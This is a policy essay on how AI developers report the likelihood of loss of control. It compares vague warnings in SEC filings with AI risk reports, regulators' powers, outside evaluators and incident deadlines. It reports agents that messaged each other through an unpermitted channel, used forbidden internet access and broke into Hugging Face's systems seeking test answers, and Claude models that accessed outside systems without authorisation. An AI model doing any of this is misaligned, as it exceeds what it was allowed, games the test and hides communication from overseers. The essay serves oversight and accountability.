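Judges were less likely to reject long, unspecific warnings. If a company moved from the first quartile to the third for lack of specificity, the probability that a judge would find its warnings inadequate fell by 13.7%. The same move in length reduced it by 7.6%. General warnings probably did better because they cover more of the things that can go wrong. When judges rejected a company's warnings, they most often cited the omission of an important risk.

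Some judges also used shortcuts. One approved Motorola's warnings partly because they ran to more than eight pages. Another accepted a company's text because it was "virtually identical" to language an appeals court had already approved.

The draft also covered the SEC, which writes to companies when it finds their warnings deficient. In about 34,000 annual filings, companies whose wording resembled that of others in their industry were less likely to get such a letter. The effect was small, about half a per cent between the first and third quartiles. Wording that was common across all industries made no difference. SEC staff specialise by industry, so they may come to see whatever a company's competitors write as normal.

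These results are correlations, and the companies with vaguer warnings may have had better lawyers or stronger cases. Still, they show how a regulator can ask for specific language but reward something else. In a sample of 200 SEC letters, the most common complaint was a lack of specificity. The SEC asked companies to add a risk in 57 of those letters and to remove a risk in only seven. A company that wanted to avoid such letters would have reason to lengthen its list of risks.

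AI regulators could likewise come to accept stock phrases as normal, because so few companies write these reports. If the first ten Model Reports all call loss of control "moderate", an official may not question the same word in the eleventh. The Code's state-of-the-art requirement gives the AI Office a reason to compare each report with the best one instead of the typical one, but officials would have to apply it that way.

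Copying may start especially fast when a risk is new. Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors* describes a study by four law professors of what 3,000 companies wrote about Covid-19 between 2020 and 2023. They found that companies copied the first disclosures in a "follow the leader" pattern, which produced a considerable amount of boilerplate. Covid-19 is a closer comparison to loss of control than most, since few companies had any experience of describing a pandemic. The study suggests that the format of the earliest public reports on loss of control could matter a great deal. The most detailed public reports currently come from Anthropic, and their conclusions use undefined terms.

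### What specific warnings were worth to readers

Investors seem to learn more from specific warnings. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, studied 14,865 annual reports filed between 2006 and 2011. They used software to count the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, then divided the total by the length of the risk-factor section. By this measure, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft" is more specific than a sentence about "one supplier" in "one of our segments". The average was about five such items per hundred words. As a check, accounting students rated 94 of the texts by hand, and their ratings correlated at 0.51 with the software's.

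When a company's warnings were more specific, its share price moved more in the three days around publication. The effect was modest, with a one-standard-deviation increase in specificity going with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement, compared with an average of about 4%. Trading volume rose by about 2%. Numbers and dates accounted for most of the effect on prices, and the names of people, places and organisations had no statistically significant effect of their own.

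Hope and colleagues also tested whether companies with more specific warnings had share prices that moved more anyway. They compared each company's 2006 specificity score with its share price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the mandate, and found no relationship. This makes it more likely that investors were reacting to the warnings themselves.

Professional analysts also benefited from specific warnings. Analysts at Morgan Stanley give each company an optimistic, a central and a pessimistic valuation. If they understand the risks, their central valuation should have larger errors when the gap between the other two is wider. In a sample of 627 cases, Hope and colleagues found this pattern for companies with very specific warnings, but not for those with very generic ones.

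Hope and colleagues found that companies that spent heavily on research and development wrote less specific warnings, presumably because they had more secrets to protect. When the sample was divided, the link between specificity and market reaction was statistically significant only for companies with no such spending. AI developers are among the most research-intensive companies, so they have strong reasons to be vague, and the study is weaker evidence that readers would benefit if their warnings were more specific.

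*How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which people became more willing to invest when a company was specific about the causes of a risk, and less willing when it was specific about the consequences. If customers and investors react to AI reports in the same way, a developer would do best to describe in detail its tests, its monitoring and how a model might evade that monitoring, and to say little about what a failure would do, including how many people it could hurt.

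### A rule that required numbers

The risk warnings in annual reports only have to be descriptive, so to see what happens when a law requires figures, we can look at an older SEC rule. In January 1997 the SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to disclose their exposure to changes in market prices, such as interest rates and exchange rates, according to *Testimony of Steven M.H. Wallman* (Wallman, 1997), given to a Senate subcommittee. Companies could choose among three quantitative formats. The last column below gives an invented loss-of-control counterpart for each.

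| Format | What a company reports | Counterpart for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Table | The amounts and due dates of its loans and other contracts | The number of agents in use and the permissions each one has |
| Sensitivity | What it would lose if prices moved by a given amount | The share of attempts that monitoring would miss if a model tried to evade it |
| Value at risk | The loss it has only a stated chance of exceeding in a stated period | The chance that a copy of a model runs outside the company within a year |

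Only value at risk includes a probability, and it nearly passes the first two tests for a likelihood estimate. For example, a company might report a 5% chance of losing more than $10 million in a day, which specifies an event, a probability and a period.

Linsmeier, Thornton and colleagues (2001), in *Do FRR 48 Disclosures Reduce Investors' Uncertainty and Diversity of Opinion*, tested whether the figures helped. They reasoned that investors trade a company's shares when interest rates move and they disagree about what this means for the company, so disclosures that reduced their uncertainty and disagreement should also reduce this trading. After companies made their first disclosures about interest rates, exchange rates and energy prices, changes in those rates and prices did lead to less trading than before. The same companies showed no such drop a year earlier, and neither did companies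 that were subject to the rule but did not disclose.

All three formats reduced trading for interest rates, but only sensitivity figures and value at risk did so for exchange rates. A table of contracts may have left investors too much to calculate. The result is mildly encouraging for AI, because sensitivity figures contain no probability. A developer that could not say how likely a model was to evade its monitoring might still report how often the monitoring would catch it, and readers could supply their own estimate of that likelihood.

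Hodder and McAnally (2001), in *SEC Market-Risk Disclosures*, warned that letting companies choose their own formats and assumptions could make the figures harder for analysts to use. The Code has the same weakness to a greater degree, because it also allows words instead of numbers. Companies could also leave some exposures out of the 1997 disclosures, which made the figures less useful, according to a study by Sribunnak and Wong that Hope and colleagues cite. A California report that covers only disasters above the statutory threshold has a similar gap.

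### Where the comparison breaks down

Market risk was unusually easy to put into numbers because companies had years of daily prices to calculate from and soon found out whether their estimates were accurate. If a bank estimates a 5% chance of losing more than a certain amount on any day, it should lose more than that on about 12 or 13 of the 250 trading days in a year. If it does so on 40, its method is wrong. Developers cannot check an estimate of catastrophic loss of control in this way, because many years could pass without a disaster even if the estimate were far too low.

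Loss of control also has no market price. Investors react to a company's warnings within days, and researchers can measure the reaction, but share prices would mainly reflect expected profits even if every AI developer were publicly traded. Most of the people who might die in an accident are neither shareholders nor customers, so a company would not necessarily pay more for capital if its report failed to inform them.

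Investors can also act on securities filings more easily than the public can act on AI reports. An investor who finds a warning too vague can sell the shares, and one who has lost money can sue. Members of the public have no such way to end their exposure to an AI model, and they rely on the Attorney General to enforce SB 53. Before 2005, private lawsuits gave companies a reason to write better warnings. California has nothing similar for AI reports, though a developer that lists its shares will have to answer to its shareholders for what it tells them.

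Most of these differences suggest that AI reports will contain more boilerplate than securities filings do. The main difference that suggests less is the number of companies. The SEC supervises thousands and has to review each one's filings only once every three years. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to cover no more than 15 companies, so the AI Office could read every Model Report in full and ask what each company means by "low".

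## Who checks the reports, and what incidents show about them

A reader can't tell whether "low" is an estimate or a stock phrase without knowing what the developer had found when it chose the word. The public seldom knows this. Regulators, outside evaluators and the developer's own staff can find out more, although California's officials have few ways to request the information.

### What officials can demand

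California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the internal-use summaries and the incident reports. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports and allows it to review reports from the public. The law does not expressly let the office demand the tests behind a summary, interview staff or examine a model. If a summary says only that the company "found no catastrophic risk", officials can ask why, but the company can decline to answer. The Attorney General could compel an answer in a lawsuit, but would first need reason to suspect a violation.

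Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify", which seems generous to the statute as it stands. They write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined Cal OES, which may help the office judge the reports it receives.

The EU's AI Office has much broader powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. It can demand documents and information, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can test a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough.

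If Company B in the earlier example reported the risk from its cloud agent as "moderate", the AI Office could test how often the agent interfered with its monitoring. But the office would need the company's answers and records to learn what the company had believed about the risk.

The AI Office took its first formal step in August 2026 by sending requests for information, which are not in themselves accusations of a violation.

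### Employees who know the private estimate

If a company publishes a risk estimate of "very low" after its researchers settled on 2%, those researchers may be the only people willing to disclose the discrepancy. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report concerns to the Attorney General, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. To be protected, the employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

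SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that the monitoring had been off for a week might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

Vague reports also make it harder to blow the whistle, because an employee can't easily show that "low" was misleading.

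### What the laws require of outside evaluators

The Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. A signatory is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. It is also exempt if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators only have to test the model, not check the developer's estimate of how likely loss of control is.

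SB 53 requires only that developers disclose third parties' involvement, so a developer can comply by reporting that there was none. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the audits that legislators dropped from SB 53 would have been annual, with results sent to the Attorney General. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol, so a developer whose protocol never mentioned likelihood could have passed.

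Illinois has since enacted a similar yearly audit requirement. Auditors must describe any material departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls, and developers must publish a summary. The audit could expose a company that skipped an estimate it had promised, but it would not affect a company that had not promised one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest checks so far have come from voluntary agreements. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the short history of the practice. In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Such findings are directly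 relevant to estimating the likelihood of loss of control, because they change the chance that somebody stops an attempt in time.

At about the same time, METR tried to assess the danger from AI agents inside four developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Meta took part even though it had refused to sign the Code.

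The terms of assessments vary considerably. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Readers therefore could not rule out that OpenAI had softened the evaluation.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), gives METR more independence. Since October, a METR team has had access similar to an employee's, and the team will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether the redacted material mattered to the conclusions.

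That right was useful almost immediately. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust, but they know that an outsider saw the evidence, which they can't know about a system card.

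In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Two of the projects could improve a likelihood estimate in different ways:

- **Apollo Research:** Six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own control or that of their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the questions of whether this happens during internal use and whether the models' reasoning would give it away. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
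- **Transluce:** In a six-week pilot, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If the tests miss a lot, a clean result should reassure readers less.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

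### Where an evaluator disagreed

METR has twice challenged Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, the use of AI to develop better AI. METR (2026) published an updated version of its critical review of the February risk report alongside the original review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. So an outside review can change what a developer publishes even without a regulator.

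The second disagreement, over the August report, was narrower. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could challenge Anthropic on the threshold because Anthropic had stated which side of it the models were on. Their agreement that the risk was "low" is harder to interpret, because they could have had very different probabilities in mind.

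### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Incident reports can show whether earlier estimates were accurate, if companies file them and include enough detail. The table compares the deadlines for a first report. In California, an event must first qualify as a critical safety incident, which usually requires a death or injury.

| Event | SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |
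| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it qualifies | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the escape of a model's weights | 15 days, if it qualifies | 5 days |
| Death | 15 days, if it qualifies | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days, if it qualifies | 15 days |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the longer deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted law counts from the day the developer discovers it. The Code likewise counts from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved. A company that rarely checks its records will therefore have little to report, and its estimates will look better than they should.

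After the first report, a signatory to the Code must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also analyse the causes, including any safeguards that failed, and report related patterns such as near misses. In California, a developer may amend its report but doesn't have to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI gave its fullest account of the July 2026 break-in on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models were under test for their hacking skills, with reduced safeguards. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol took part too. The main events were:

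- **12 May:** During training, an agent left the first message for other agents through a channel they had no permission to use.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access.
- **5 July:** After an outage, the security team opened an incident. The leaders handling it did not know how significant the agents' communication was, and testing later resumed.
- **11–12 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test.
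- **19–20 July:** An alert led OpenAI to the activity, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI first told the public on 21 July, in a post that credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the warning signs from May (OpenAI, 2026). A single report filed within 15 days might well have left those signs out too. They are among the most important facts for judging OpenAI's risk estimates, because they show that a company can notice a problem seven weeks before it understands it.

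METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, with three people on site for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions beyond what they noted. The investigation's scope was a bigger limit than the redactions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excludes the missed signs in May. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

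### Three incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

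News coverage has tended to merge these incidents with OpenAI's. Kuang (2026) writes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that agents from both companies broke away from testing environments. According to Anthropic, its models did not deliberately escape. They had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open, and they mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

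The models responded differently when that belief became hard to sustain. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but this did not make it stop. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was not. A newer research model stopped after concluding that its target was real.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both operations and alignment. The faults it named in the models were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then the UK AI Security Institute had also reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

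Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If that were the true rate, a developer that ran 10,000 independent tests would have about a 65% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. But it is not a good estimate of how likely the models are to misbehave. Four of the six runs came from the same exercise, and in most of the remaining 141,000 runs the model may never have had an open route to the internet. Misbehaviour could have been far more common among the runs that had one.

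### What the earlier reports had led readers to expect

None of these incidents proves a published risk rating wrong. In June, Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 "very low", but its ratings concern catastrophes, and the worst of its three incidents exposed credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data. OpenAI's framework stated that safeguards should withstand misaligned models but gave no estimate of how likely they were to fail, so there was no estimate for the break-in to contradict.

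The reports had identified some of the weaknesses involved. Anthropic writes that its earlier system cards described both of the faults it later blamed, and in April it had graded its monitoring "weak" on several pathways. It had not estimated the chance that these weaknesses would combine to cause a harmful event of ordinary size.

Suppose one company estimates a 1% chance that one of its models will break into another organisation's systems within six months, and a second company estimates 30% for similar models. If a model from each company then does so, a reader who had trusted both forecasts equally should favour the second company's method by 30 to 1. If both companies had only rated the risk "low", the reader would have learned almost nothing about which method was better.

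The incidents also showed how a developer might miscalculate its risk. OpenAI found that its monitoring, which was not running on those tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If monitoring catches 90% of the attempts it covers, but covers only 80% of a company's AI activity, it catches 72% of attempts overall, assuming they are spread evenly. A report that gives the 90% without the 80% makes the company look much safer than it is. Anthropic had a similar gap and acknowledges that its security work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

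A model's propensity can also depend heavily on its setting. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. A developer that measured the customer version and applied the result to its internal tests could therefore underestimate the rate by a factor of 100.

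OpenAI has since set a target that outsiders could use to judge its next estimate. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI could publish how often staff meet this target.

Neither company's account mentions a report to Cal OES or the AI Office, though either company may have made one. Anthropic published its account six days after finding its incidents, and OpenAI published within two days of its alert. Both were well within California's 15-day reporting deadline, although SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose anything.

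### California's response

Newsom's September executive order addressed that gap. Kuang reports that it gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and how to require that models can be shut down in an emergency.

The order also directed agencies to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The laws address part of an earlier objection from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no agreed standards.

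SB 813 came close to addressing likelihood. The version before the Assembly committee in July 2026 would have had a state commission write standards for judging whether a model's risk was appropriate, given the "severity and likelihood of potential harms". Legislators then changed the bill, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the signed law as a voluntary framework. The law's working groups might still include likelihood in a standard, but a developer that disliked the standard could choose not to participate.

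| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it require a likelihood estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| September executive order | In force, but directed at state agencies | No |
| SB 813 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, because taking part is voluntary |
| AB 1405 | Signed | No; it concerns auditors |
| November proposals | Recommendations only | Not among the main proposals, though state standards could |

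The November proposals go furthest. Besides state standards and compulsory independent testing, the Governor of California lists wider incident reporting and powers to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Compulsory testing would produce more evidence but wouldn't require anyone to use it to estimate how likely harm is. The shutdown power might prompt such an estimate, because an official would need one to decide whether to switch off a model used by millions of people.

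Anthropic's proposal for regulation, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, addresses likelihood more directly. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and could question the developer about the "likelihood of catastrophic risks". They would then publish whether they agreed with the overall level of risk it reported in each category. They could therefore ask what the developer meant by "low" before agreeing with it.
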